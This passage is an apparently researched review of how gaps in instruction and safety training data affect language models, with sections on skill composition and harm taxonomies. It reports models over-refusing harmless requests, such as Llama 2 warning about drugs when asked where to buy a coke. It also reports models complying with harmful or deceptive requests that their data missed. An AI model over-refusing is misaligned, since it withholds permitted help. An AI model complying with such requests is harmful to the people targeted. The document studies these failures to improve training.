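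Li and colleagues compared this method with seven other ways of writing synthetic data. Three of the tasks were detecting toxic requests, judging which of two answers is better, and following general instructions:

| Task and score | Baseline | Best other synthetic method | Feature coverage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (area under the precision-recall curve, %) | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
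| Judging answers (accuracy, %) | 62.9 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Instruction following (win rate adjusted for answer length, %) | 1.8 | 11.3 | 20.3 |

It also did best on a fourth task, steering a model's behaviour. On instruction following, 2,000 of its examples gave results comparable to 300,000 from Magpie, an earlier method.

Across eight datasets, feature coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with performance on toxicity detection, while ordinary measures of variety correlated with it only weakly. In a more direct test, the researchers varied what share of the missing features the new examples covered, from 30% to 100%. Performance rose with coverage even when they kept the number of new examples at 200. This is better evidence than the correlation because a larger dataset can't explain the improvement.

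The same synthetic examples also helped other models. The team used a Llama model to find missing features and write examples, then trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on those examples. Toxicity detection improved by about 10, 20 and 17 points respectively. For Qwen, features found in Llama gave better results than features found in Qwen itself, so the model being trained isn't always the best one for finding gaps.

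The method can only find features that the anchor set activates. If the anchor set doesn't include a tenant's question, the method won't identify a document-checking feature as missing unless some other text activates that feature. GPT-4o mini can also discard a relevant feature by mistake. Li and colleagues add that features from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning, which can depend on several layers working together.

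A feature isn't quite the same as a skill. A news story about a burglary might activate the robbery feature, which would then count as covered. But the story gives the model no practice in responding to someone who wants help with a burglary.

### Directions in a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026) looks for a much smaller number of broad skills. Its method, AutoSkill, starts from the idea that different models may organise the same data differently, so one human-written list of skills may not suit them all.

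For mathematical reasoning, AutoSkill combines a model's activations from every layer and averages them over each worked solution, which gives one vector $a_i$ per example. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these vectors vary most:

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \sum_i \left(w \cdot (a_i - \bar{a})\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average vector. The next direction captures as much of the remaining variation as possible at right angles to the first, and so on. To interpret a direction, the team shows GPT-5 the examples at its two ends and asks for a summary of the contrast.

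Kang and colleagues ran this on the same mathematics data with two models. These are the first three directions:

| Direction | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbolic calculus / conceptual discrete reasoning | Symbolic calculus / combinatorial strategy proofs |
| 2 | Elementary numerical work / advanced theory | Elementary numerical work / abstract theorems |
| 3 | Short arithmetic answers / long rigorous proofs | Abstract proofs / concrete numbers and geometry |

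The two models organise the data along different axes, as the paper concludes, but the axes may differ less than it suggests. The first two contrasts look quite similar across the models, and some of the remaining difference may come from how GPT-5 worded its summaries. The paper also mentions that symbolic calculus is at the positive end of Llama's first direction and the negative end of Qwen's, but this has no significance because principal component analysis chooses arbitrarily which end is positive.

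This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that features transfer between models. Two models could share many features but differ in which ones account for most of the variation in a dataset.

To choose training data, Kang and colleagues treated the two ends of ten directions as 20 candidate skills. They trained Llama briefly on 1,000 examples of each candidate and found that the results predicted those of full training fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. They then used the most promising candidate to select the data for the main comparison.

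With 10,000 AutoSkill examples, Qwen scored 60.8% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 50.0% with random examples. It scored 28.0% compared with 20.0% on harder competition problems, but 84.5% compared with 86.0% on grade-school maths. The best alternative, a synthetic dataset built around skills that people had defined, averaged 56.3% over the three tests, compared with 57.8% for AutoSkill. With Llama and 1,000 examples, AutoSkill beat random choice by about four points on MATH-500 and by one or two points on the other tests.

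These figures may be slightly too high. The paper's pilot results come from MATH-500, which is also one of the final tests, so choosing a direction by those results could favour that test. However, Qwen's gain on the competition problems is similar.

The directions can also steer a model without further training. When the team pushed Llama's activations towards symbolic calculus, the share of MATH-500 problems that Llama solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 71.0% to 75.8%. Clusters of ordinary text embeddings were less useful for selecting data, and none produced a model that beat the random baseline by as much as one point on average.

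These reasoning experiments show that the directions can identify useful training data. They don't show that broad coverage helps, because selecting examples from one end of one direction makes the training set narrower. A separate safety experiment was designed for broad coverage. A model refused more adversarial requests after training on adversarial examples spread widely across its activation space than after training on randomly chosen ones.

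AutoSkill is also likely to overlook rare skills. If a skill moves the activations a distance $d$ and occurs in a share $p$ of examples, it adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance in that direction. A skill found in half the examples adds $0.25d^2$, while one found in 1 in 10,000 adds about $0.0001d^2$, or 2,500 times less. A rare skill would therefore be unlikely to get its own direction among the first ten. Kang and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that some skills may not correspond to straight lines and that their summaries of the directions are sometimes coarse.

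### What counts as complete

Average distance and the Vendi Score have no reference set, so they can't measure coverage. The other methods get theirs from different places:

| Method | Reference set | Source |
|---|---|---|
| InsTag | 6,587 tags | ChatGPT's descriptions of open datasets |
| Cognition-Domain-Task | 9,504 combinations | Psychology, earlier taxonomies and the researchers' edits |
| Grid count | Cells on a map | An embedding model and a pool of instructions |
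| Feature coverage | Relevant features active in the anchor set | A sparse autoencoder and GPT-4o mini |
| AutoSkill | Main directions of variation | The model's own activations on a pool of examples |

Language models help build most of these reference sets, and similar models often write the training data. If a model treats two kinds of request as one, it may write examples of only one kind and tag both the same way, so the gap doesn't show up in the measured coverage.

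Tagging with a different model would help only if that model can distinguish the two kinds, and models from different companies often produce similar ideas. A Good-Turing estimate, which uses the number of tags that occur only once, wouldn't reveal the problem because the missing kind never gets its own tag.

A reference written without the teacher model's help is more likely to include what the model leaves out. The 322 questions from students in Warsaw were a small reference of this kind, and they showed that the model-written set had nothing about the academic calendar. The O*NET catalogue could serve as a reference for work, but it wouldn't help much with grief or a dispute with a landlord. For those, a developer could ask people who regularly handle such problems, such as staff at a bereavement charity or a housing advice service.

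Suppose advisers at a housing service list 100 kinds of question that tenants bring them, and the training data contain 80. The developer then has a coverage figure of 80% that doesn't depend on which housing problems the teacher model generates, and a list of 20 gaps to fill. If the advisers produced their list independently, 80% is also a rough estimate of the data's coverage of similar needs that the advisers left out. That estimate would be too high if the advisers and the teacher model tend to omit the same things.

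The developer could also give each kind of request a weight $w_r$ for how often it occurs or how much harm a bad answer would do. Coverage would then be

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_{r \in R,\; n_r > 0} w_r}{\sum_{r \in R} w_r},$$

where $R$ is the advisers' list and $n_r$ is the number of training examples of kind $r$. If advice on an illegal eviction has a weight of 10 and each of the other 99 kinds has a weight of 1, leaving out eviction lowers coverage by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 point in the unweighted version. People have to choose these weights, and no measurement of the text alone can supply them.

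External lists also have gaps. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, for example, describes mental abilities, so it probably doesn't cover the skill of comforting someone. Similarly, only people who know that an advice service exists will contact it.

Someone also has to match the list to the training data, and a developer would probably want a model to do that for hundreds of thousands of requests. This can bring back the original problem, because a model asked whether the data include checking a landlord's claim against a lease might count any exercise with a passage about housing and some questions. People should therefore read at least a sample of the matches, especially for the kinds of request where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

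## Experiments that vary the breadth of training data

A gap in a training set matters only if it makes the trained model perform worse. Comparing published datasets is a poor way to test this, because they differ in too many respects at once. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores of Llama 3 8B after training on each of eleven datasets. On the chat test AlpacaEval 2.0, the model scored 9.1 after training on 6.47 million examples from GenQA and 22.7 after training on 300,000 from Magpie. Size doesn't explain the difference, but breadth may not either, since the sets also differ in difficulty and in the quality of their answers.

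A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same number of examples, include a skill in only one of the two training sets, and then test both copies on that skill.

### Taking one skill out

Direct tests of this kind seem to be rare. *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023) describes one in which researchers trained a small model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, on tasks based on experience in a simulated world, leaving out one task at a time. The model was significantly worse at generating plans when it had not trained on plan generation, and leaving out activity recognition or the tracking of an object's path also lowered its score on the corresponding test. However, it did better on counting questions when it had not trained on them, possibly because it had learned to count from other tasks.

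Removing a task can also shrink the training set, which might lower scores by itself. In the Tulu 3 experiment, leaving out the persona data hurt precise instruction following far more than coding or maths. A smaller training set alone would probably have affected the scores more evenly, so size probably isn't the whole explanation.

How much a gap costs also depends on whether other data can stand in for what is missing. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond IID*, estimated this for 29 categories of request, such as Python, translation and creative writing. They started with 1,000 examples of each category, added 2,000 more of one category at a time, and trained Qwen-1.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on the results. They then measured how well each model predicted reference answers in every category. For categories $i$ and $j$, they calculated

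$$\gamma_{ij} = \text{average}\left(\frac{\text{gain on } j \text{ from adding } i}{\text{gain on } j \text{ from adding } j}\right).$$

A value of 0.5 means that an example from category $i$ is worth about half an example from category $j$. If several values are high for a missing category, the other categories may partly make up for it. But many values were negative. Adding programming examples, for instance, helped with maths and coding but made the models worse at science knowledge and open-domain questions.

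Zhao and colleagues also removed each category in turn to see where else performance fell. They concluded that maths and coding are foundations for other categories, while creative writing and role-playing depend on skills learned from other categories. If so, a gap in one category of data can weaken performance in another. Their measure, how well a model predicts reference answers, is only a proxy, because a model can improve on it without becoming more useful to the person asking.

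Models can also improve at skills absent from their instruction data. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) kept three groups of tasks out of training: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering factual questions from memory, and commonsense reasoning. As the researchers added up to seven other groups, average performance on the missing three rose and showed no sign of levelling off. Of the added groups, only sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. Adding groups also added tasks, so the improvement may not come from breadth alone. The results also don't show whether training on the missing tasks would have helped more.

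### Many rules or many examples of each

The breadth of a real dataset is hard to change without changing something else. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) avoids this problem by using an artificial task. The model receives a replacement rule and a string of letters, and must apply the rule to the first match. For example, if the rule is to replace "an" with "ot", "banana" becomes "botana".

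In one experiment, researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples each, varying the number of different rules in those examples. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even though their training data had more than 3,000 examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. The change occurred abruptly at around 400 rules.

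Making some rules far more common than others in the training data did little harm when there were 10,000 rules. With only 1,000, accuracy fell steeply once a few rules dominated, because many of the others then had hardly any examples.

All these rules call for the same skill, finding and replacing text, so a developer can't use the threshold to decide how many skills to list. In a part of the experiment closer to a coverage gap, Zhang and colleagues restricted the training rules to strings with a strong pattern: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated sequences (abcabc) or mirrored sequences (abccbaabc). They then tested the models on rules with less regular strings.

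Models trained on one of these patterns could apply new rules of the same kind, but their accuracy on the less restricted rules was zero. Mixing repeated letters with repeated sequences didn't help, but mixing all three patterns did, provided the training set had more than 500 rules. So more examples of a familiar kind couldn't make up for missing kinds, but the model didn't need to see every kind.

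The network in this experiment was trained from scratch, so the results can't show what pretraining would contribute. The researchers therefore also trained Llama 2 7B on a harder task, in which the model had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. The training set always had 40,000 examples, but the number of different instructions varied. With few instructions, the model learned only to return the sentence unchanged when the rule didn't apply. With more, it learned to do the replacement and encryption. Pretraining did not remove the need for varied instructions on this task, although the researchers had chosen one that Llama was unlikely to know already.

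### Replacing narrow data with broad data

The same researchers then turned to ordinary training data. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, started with UltraInteract, a dataset of difficult maths, coding and logic problems. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraInteract alone, or replaced part of it with one of two broader sets, OpenOrca and Alpaca. The table shows the score on IFEval, the test of precise instruction following, and the average without it:

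| Training data | Examples | IFEval | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraInteract | 20,000 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| UltraInteract | 80,000 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| Half UltraInteract, half OpenOrca | 20,000 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| Half UltraInteract, half Alpaca | 20,000 | 36.4 | 51.5 |

Quadrupling the narrow UltraInteract data did not improve precise instruction following, as measured by IFEval, though it raised the other scores by about four points. Replacing half of the smaller set with OpenOrca raised IFEval by more than 18 points. Replacing half with Alpaca raised it by 11, and also brought the other scores up to the level that UltraInteract reached with four times as many examples. This is some of the best evidence that adding more data of the same kind doesn't fill a gap in skill coverage. But OpenOrca and Alpaca also differ from UltraInteract in style and difficulty, so breadth may not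 explain all of the improvement.

Some general data can help a model specialized in coding. Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on 20,000 coding examples, then replaced some of them with general requests from Alpaca. The model averaged 64.2 on four coding tests with only coding examples, 67.1 with 2,000 general requests, and 64.5 with 5,000. Even 75,000 coding examples alone gave only 66.4.

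These differences are smaller than they look. One of the tests, HumanEval, has 164 problems, so the best mixture's lead of about six points on it amounts to roughly ten problems. Two of the other tests are stricter versions of HumanEval and a similar test, MBPP, so they don't provide independent evidence. A second model, CodeQwen 7B, showed a similar pattern. It scored 65.4 with pure coding data and 68.5 when 1,000 general and 1,000 reasoning examples replaced some of that data. A little breadth probably helps these models, but different tests could easily have given a different best proportion.

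### From the least varied set to the most

Replacing one data source with another changes more than breadth. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by drawing every training set from the same pool of 117,000 requests, collected from four open datasets. They had one Llama model with 70 billion parameters rewrite all the answers to reduce the effect of differences in answer quality. They then built series of datasets, typically seven per series, ranging from least to most varied while keeping the number of examples at 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000.

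The researchers varied the data by the number of topic clusters, InsTag-style tags, or different tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). They left very common and very rare tokens out of the count. They applied each method separately to the requests and to the answers. For the main experiments, they trained Llama 2 7B and had a judge compare its chat answers with those of a model trained on a random 10,000 examples. A score of 50 means the two are equally good.

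The fitted trends imply these changes in score from the least to the most varied set:

| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of requests | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of requests | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in requests | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of answers | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of answers | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in answers | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

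A wider range of topics or tags in the requests helped modestly, and the benefit shrank as the datasets grew. One explanation is that a larger sample contains more of what matters, even when researchers try to keep it narrow.

Variety in the answers' tokens had a larger effect, which grew with the size of the dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learns to produce the answers, not the requests. Longer answers don't seem to explain the result, since it held when the team kept answers to roughly 500 tokens. But the clear positive trend disappeared when they measured variety in whole words instead of the model's tokens. If richer content were the cause, the trend should probably appear with words too, so the reason remains unclear.

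The judge was the same model that wrote the training answers, which could have favoured some of the trained models. Two other judges, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, gave similar trends on a set of models trained on answers with varied tokens, so the choice of judge is less of a concern for those models. However, the topic and tag trends are small enough that even a modest bias could matter.

The scores are averages over general chat requests, so they may hide a large drop on a topic missing from the training data. If a topic makes up 2% of the test and the model's score on it falls by 50 points, the average falls by only one point. Li and colleagues did not separately test the topics that each training set left out. Their results show that breadth helps on average, but not whether a model trained without questions about leases becomes bad at answering them.

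Du and colleagues ran a related experiment with their Infinity Instruct Subject data, a set of about 1.5 million synthetic examples. They built subsets of 20,000 examples that differed in both coverage and depth. They measured coverage as the logarithm of a grid count like the one described earlier, on a map of 200 × 200 cells. They measured depth by combining the number of skill and knowledge tags on an example with how poorly the base model predicts it.

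Llama 3 8B improved on two chat tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, as either coverage or depth rose. At this size, performance seemed more sensitive to coverage than to depth. Because every subset has the same number of examples, a larger dataset can't explain the trend. Still, other properties of the requests may have changed along with coverage and depth, and neither test shows whether the model got better at the skills that had previously been missing.

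The pool that the subsets come from is also limited. The map has 40,000 cells, so 20,000 examples can fill at most half of them. Du and colleagues had earlier removed tags that appeared fewer than 100 times in a collection of about seven million examples. Their method then deliberately favoured examples with uncommon tags, but only among the tags that remained.

### Practice at combining skills

A dataset can contain examples of two skills but no request that needs both. There are too many possible combinations to cover them all. With 100 skills, there are 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. A developer therefore has to hope that a model trained on some combinations can handle others.

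Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested whether models can learn to combine skills, using a set of 101 language skills. A model receives a topic and $k$ skills, and must write about the topic using all the skills in at most $k-1$ sentences, or in one sentence if $k$ is 1. The researchers put the 53 literary and rhetorical skills in the training group and held out the other 48, which include skills in logic, common sense and understanding what other people think.

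GPT-4 wrote and graded the training texts, and only those with full marks stayed in the set. The final data had 4,077 texts with one skill, 6,277 with two and 3,603 with three. The team trained Llama 2 13B on different parts of this set and then asked it to combine held-out skills on new topics. These are the shares of its texts that received full marks:

| Training texts | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
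|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| One skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

Training on single skills made the model much better at using them one at a time, but barely improved its ability to combine three. Training on pairs and triples of literary skills did improve that ability, even when the test used triples of other skills. Mistral 7B's score for combining three skills rose from 8% to 49% after training on the full set. The main findings also held when Claude 3 Opus graded the texts, so they don't depend on GPT-4's possible bias toward its own style.

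The 4,077 single-skill texts used in fine-tuning covered all 101 skills, including the held-out ones. Only combinations involving the held-out skills were missing, although the paper describes the skills themselves as never present. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can combine skills in ways they have not practised, but not that they can do so without examples of each skill.

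The training sets in the table also differ in size, so some of the gains could come from having more data. In a separate comparison, the team trained Llama on either about 10,000 texts with one or two skills each, or 8,000 texts of which about 2,000 had three. The smaller set gave significantly better results for every number of skills from two to five, so the amount of data does not explain the benefit of training on texts that combine more skills.

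*Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, published in January 2026, proposes a way to choose which combinations to practise. The method, called STEPS, links skills that often occur together in existing requests and groups them into a tree. Starting from one skill, it repeatedly adds the skill that contributes the most new information about the tree's structure:

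$$x_{i+1} = \arg\max_{v} H(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_i).$$

Here $H$ is the information that skill $v$ adds to those already chosen. This favours skills from different parts of the tree. STEPS avoids absurd combinations by searching nearby branches first and gradually widening the search.

The researchers compared 4,000 of these examples with 4,000 from Instruct-SkillMix, which pairs skills at random. The table shows scores on WildBench, a test made from difficult requests by real users:

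| Model and training data | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with Instruct-SkillMix | 32.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Base model with STEPS | 35.1 | 23.0 | 11.3 |
| Official assistant, no extra training | 45.4 | 34.2 | 28.6 |
| Official assistant with Instruct-SkillMix | 39.6 | 30.8 | 10.3 |
| Official assistant with STEPS | 45.7 | 36.3 | 29.0 |

STEPS did better than random pairing throughout, but it barely improved two of the three official assistants. It also did worse than Instruct-SkillMix on the creative requests when training started from the base version of Llama. The comparison may slightly favor STEPS. Kaur and colleagues reported an AlpacaEval score of 29.8% for a version of Instruct-SkillMix with Mistral 7B v0.2, while the later paper reports only 17.2% for Instruct-SkillMix with v0.3. The different versions of Mistral may explain part of the gap.

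More variety can lower performance. When the researchers removed the limit on the search and maximised the new information, the official Llama assistant's score fell from 34.2 to 29.3, apparently because combinations that are too far apart produce incoherent requests.

The paper also reports that adding 500 two-skill examples to 4,000 single-skill examples raised Llama's score from −22.8 to 23.9. The first figure is close to the untrained model's −25.7, so the single-skill examples had taught it almost nothing. The jump probably reflects more than practice at combining skills. The new examples may also have contained better answers. As in the other experiments on combinations, the researchers did not leave a skill out of the taxonomy and then test for it.

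### What pretraining already supplies

Two papers published in 2023 provided the strongest early evidence that breadth might matter little. One was LIMA, which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model gains nearly all of its abilities in pretraining. But LIMA's experiments gave stronger evidence against the importance of volume than against the importance of breadth. A small model trained on 2,000 varied questions from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange gave better answers than one trained on 2,000 how-to questions from wikiHow. Zhou and colleagues noted that the two sites differ in other ways too, so this comparison only suggests that breadth helps. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold brought no clear improvement.

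The other paper is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which Kaur and colleagues cite for the view that a model's basic capabilities come from pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but on benchmarks the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not heavily cover. The models had copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy, and the team concluded that developers would gain more from improving base models than from imitating proprietary models.

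Many people take this finding to mean that instruction data can't add abilities, but it is also consistent with the concern about gaps in skill coverage. The models lagged on tasks that the data barely covered. Raters who looked only at general requests did not notice this weakness, just as an overall chat score can hide poor performance on a particular topic.

The later experiments are easier to reconcile with these papers if one distinguishes a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but does not use it when asked. The two failures look the same in a single answer, but a researcher can tell them apart by putting worked examples in the prompt, sampling several answers, or training on a few examples and seeing whether performance recovers quickly.

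LIMA's trouble with conversation seems to have been mostly a failure to use abilities it already had, since training on 30 dialogues largely fixed it. Llama's trouble with single skills in Zhao and colleagues' experiment probably had the same cause. Each skill has a Wikipedia entry, so Llama's pretraining data very likely covered it, and training on about 40 texts per skill nearly doubled the model's success rate. Some of that gain may come from learning to keep to one sentence.

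An algebra task in *Only-IF* requires something closer to learning a new ability. Mistral 7B had to apply an unfamiliar rule, such as the factorisation of $a^2 - b^2$, to part of a long expression. Zhang and colleagues first checked that the pretrained model found this difficult, with and without examples in the prompt. They then trained it on 50,000 examples, and the more rules these covered, the better it applied rules it had never seen. The model could still draw on the algebra it knew from pretraining.

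Both kinds of failure give the tenant with the lease dispute a wrong answer, but the difference matters to the developer. A few dozen examples may be enough to fix one kind, while the other might require a better base model.

Larger models may suffer less from gaps because they learn more during pretraining. GPT-4 could combine five skills reasonably well without the special training that Llama 2 13B needed to combine even three some of the time. But most models in these experiments have 13 billion parameters or fewer. Li and colleagues found that varied tokens in the answers also helped Llama 2 70B, but they did not repeat their topic and tag experiments at that size. GPT-4's success is not conclusive either, because OpenAI has not published its instruction data, which may have included many examples of combining skills.

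## Harm taxonomies and what models refuse

Developers usually decide what a model should refuse by starting from a harm taxonomy, which is a list of kinds of harm, and generating requests and refusals for each entry. Gaps in the resulting data can lead the model to answer a harmful request because nothing like it was on the list, or to refuse a harmless one because it resembles a listed harm.

### Two letters to a tenant

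Suppose one landlord asks for a letter that will make his tenant think she has to leave by Friday, although her lease runs until June. Another asks for a letter telling his tenant that her lease ends in June and that he won't renew it. Both requests have the same topic and call for the same writing skill, but the first letter is a deception that could cost someone her home. Here is how a model might respond after three kinds of training:

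| Training examples about leaving a tenancy | Deceptive letter | Honest letter |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probably writes it | Writes it |
| Deceptive letters only, with refusals | Declines | May decline |
| Both letters, each with a suitable response | Declines | Writes it |

If the training set has no examples of this kind of request, the model might refuse to write the deceptive letter only if it has learned to refuse something similar, such as fraud. If the set has only refusals, every example with a landlord, a tenant and a leaving date ends in a refusal, so refusing all such requests fits the data perfectly. It no longer fits once the set includes harmless requests that get an answer.

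*HazardArena* (2026) gives a measured robotics example of the first row. The researchers trained π0, a model that turns instructions into a robot's movements, only on safe tasks. It completed 46.0% of the safe test tasks and 39.6% of the matching unsafe tasks, such as one about mixing cleaning products. After training that also included refusals, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the unsafe ones. The researchers caution that a low completion rate doesn't by itself prove that the model recognised the danger.

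### What audits of harm lists have found

For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) pooled the categories from ten earlier sets of harmful requests and split broad ones, such as "illegal activities", into narrower ones. GPT-4 then sorted the requests into the new list, and four authors read every request that didn't fit to decide whether the list needed another category. They repeated this until all four agreed that it didn't. The final list has 44 categories.

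The earlier sets were very uneven. They had many requests about fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes, but only about a third as many about self-harm as about fraud. Requests involving violations of personal information or crimes involving animals were also scarce, and few of the earlier sets included requests for legal advice or political campaigning. The team built a balanced set of 440 requests, ten per category, and wrote new ones where the old sets had too few.

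This procedure can find a missing category only if one of the ten sets contains a request that belongs to it. Even then, GPT-4 might have classified a deceptive eviction letter as fraud, just as document checking can be hidden under the label "reading comprehension".

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-Bench 2024*, started from laws and company policies instead of earlier tests. They extracted risks from eight government regulations in the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of nine AI companies. This gave 314 narrow categories in 45 groups. They then checked how many of the 45 groups three existing benchmarks covered:

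| Benchmark | Its own categories | Groups covered, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7 | 12 |
| HEx-PHI | 11 | 23 |
| SALAD-Bench | 66 | 32 |

The count of 66 for SALAD-Bench comes from *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of refusals in training data. SALAD-Bench combines eight earlier datasets and has more categories than there are groups, but it still misses 13 of the groups.

The groups missing from all three benchmarks include automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity, discouraging people from taking part in democracy, and unfair market practices. Of the 45 groups, 21 appeared in at most one benchmark. These gaps are in tests rather than training sets, but a developer who relies on such tests could easily miss a gap in training too.

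When Zeng and colleagues ran 22 models on 5,694 requests, automated decision-making was among the groups of requests refused least often. In one request, a bank's assistant has to decide whether a man with a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000 qualifies for a $50,000 loan. Most models decided such cases without warning against using the answer for a real decision.

The models may have answered because their developers wanted them to, rather than because nobody had tested for this. At least one of the three benchmarks covers each of the other two groups that the team singles out for low refusal rates, which are political persuasion and advice in regulated industries such as medicine and law. Of the more than 50 models that Xie and colleagues tested, only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice, and a tenant who needed that advice would be worse off if the others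 had refused too. Zeng and colleagues count only refusals as successes, so their scores don't distinguish an oversight from a deliberate choice.

Laws and policies also have gaps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises AIR-Bench for not specifying what risks might emerge outside institutional frameworks, and for testing only single exchanges. *Cannot or Should Not?* points out that harm taxonomies also omit requests a model should decline because it can't fulfil them, such as a question about an image when it can read only text. A developer who generates all refusals from a harm taxonomy would leave these requests out.

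### Languages, places and groups

A model may also fail to refuse a listed harm when the request takes an unfamiliar form. Xie and colleagues rewrote their 440 requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments and translations into languages such as Tamil and Malayalam. Models were inconsistent across these versions, particularly in uncommon dialects and languages with little training text. Translating the training data, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Ultra, should help.

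What counts as a harm also varies from place to place. Xie and colleagues note that hate speech can be a crime in Germany but often has constitutional protection in the United States. They made their categories narrow partly so that developers can choose which ones to enforce. AIR-Bench draws on regulations from only three jurisdictions, so a harm that only Indian or Brazilian law addresses would have to appear in a company policy to be included.

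Broad harm categories can hide differences in how often models refuse. In AIR-Bench, models refused requests for hate speech more consistently than requests in any other category. All the models refused most requests for hate speech about age, but many had low refusal rates for hate speech about gender, occupation or genetic information. Within the self-harm category, models refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders.

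*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found a similar inconsistency in Mistral 7B with safety instructions. The model refused to justify discrimination against non-binary and Romani people but complied when the targets were trans or disabled people. Gaps in the training data could explain such differences, but outsiders can't check because companies rarely publish that data. The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

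### Harmless requests that look harmful

Röttger and colleagues built XSTest mainly to measure over-refusal. It has 250 harmless questions and 200 harmful counterparts, which they made by slightly editing the harmless ones. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

Meta's Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation), fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned about illegal substances. Without the system prompt, those figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Mistral 7B without safety instructions refused almost none of the harmless questions, but it also complied with most of the harmful ones, so a low rate of over-refusal doesn't by itself show that a model can tell the two apart.

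Röttger and colleagues suggest that words like "killing" occurred mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training. If they're right, the model lacked harmless examples of these words, and its over-refusal results from a coverage gap. They could not confirm this because Meta had not published the data.

Later work tested this idea by adding harmless examples. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) created 16,000 harmless requests that look harmful, using the 44 categories from SORRY-Bench. One model writes a request, another judges whether it's really unsafe, and the first revises it. The pipeline keeps the request only if at least one of several models refuses it and a final check finds it harmless.

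That selection makes the test hard, so its refusal rates aren't estimates of how often ordinary users encounter over-refusal. Among the 29 models tested, widely used ones such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of the requests, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.5%. Larger models didn't reliably answer more. Llama 3.2 1B answered 78.4%, compared with 56.3% for Llama 3.1 405B.

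The team then trained base models on 12,000 examples from Tulu 3's data, either alone or with 1,300 FalseReject examples. OR-Bench is a separate collection of harmless requests that look harmful, and the team used a difficult subset of it. These are the shares of harmless requests that the models flatly refused:

| Model | Test | Tulu 3 data only | With FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | FalseReject | 42.6% | 1.2% |
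| Llama 3 8B | OR-Bench | 55.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | FalseReject | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | OR-Bench | 46.7% | 22.5% |

Refusals almost disappeared on FalseReject's own test, which was built the same way as its training data, but fell much less on OR-Bench. Some of what the models learned therefore seems specific to the kind of request in FalseReject.

The scoring has a weakness too, because a model could score 100% on both harmless and harmful requests without being able to tell them apart. The training responses discuss both a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, answer the safe one and warn about the other. Zhang and colleagues count such a response as a success for either kind of request. A model that responded to everything this way would give both landlords a careful explanation of notice periods, which would do little harm.

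### Prompts that disappear in filtering

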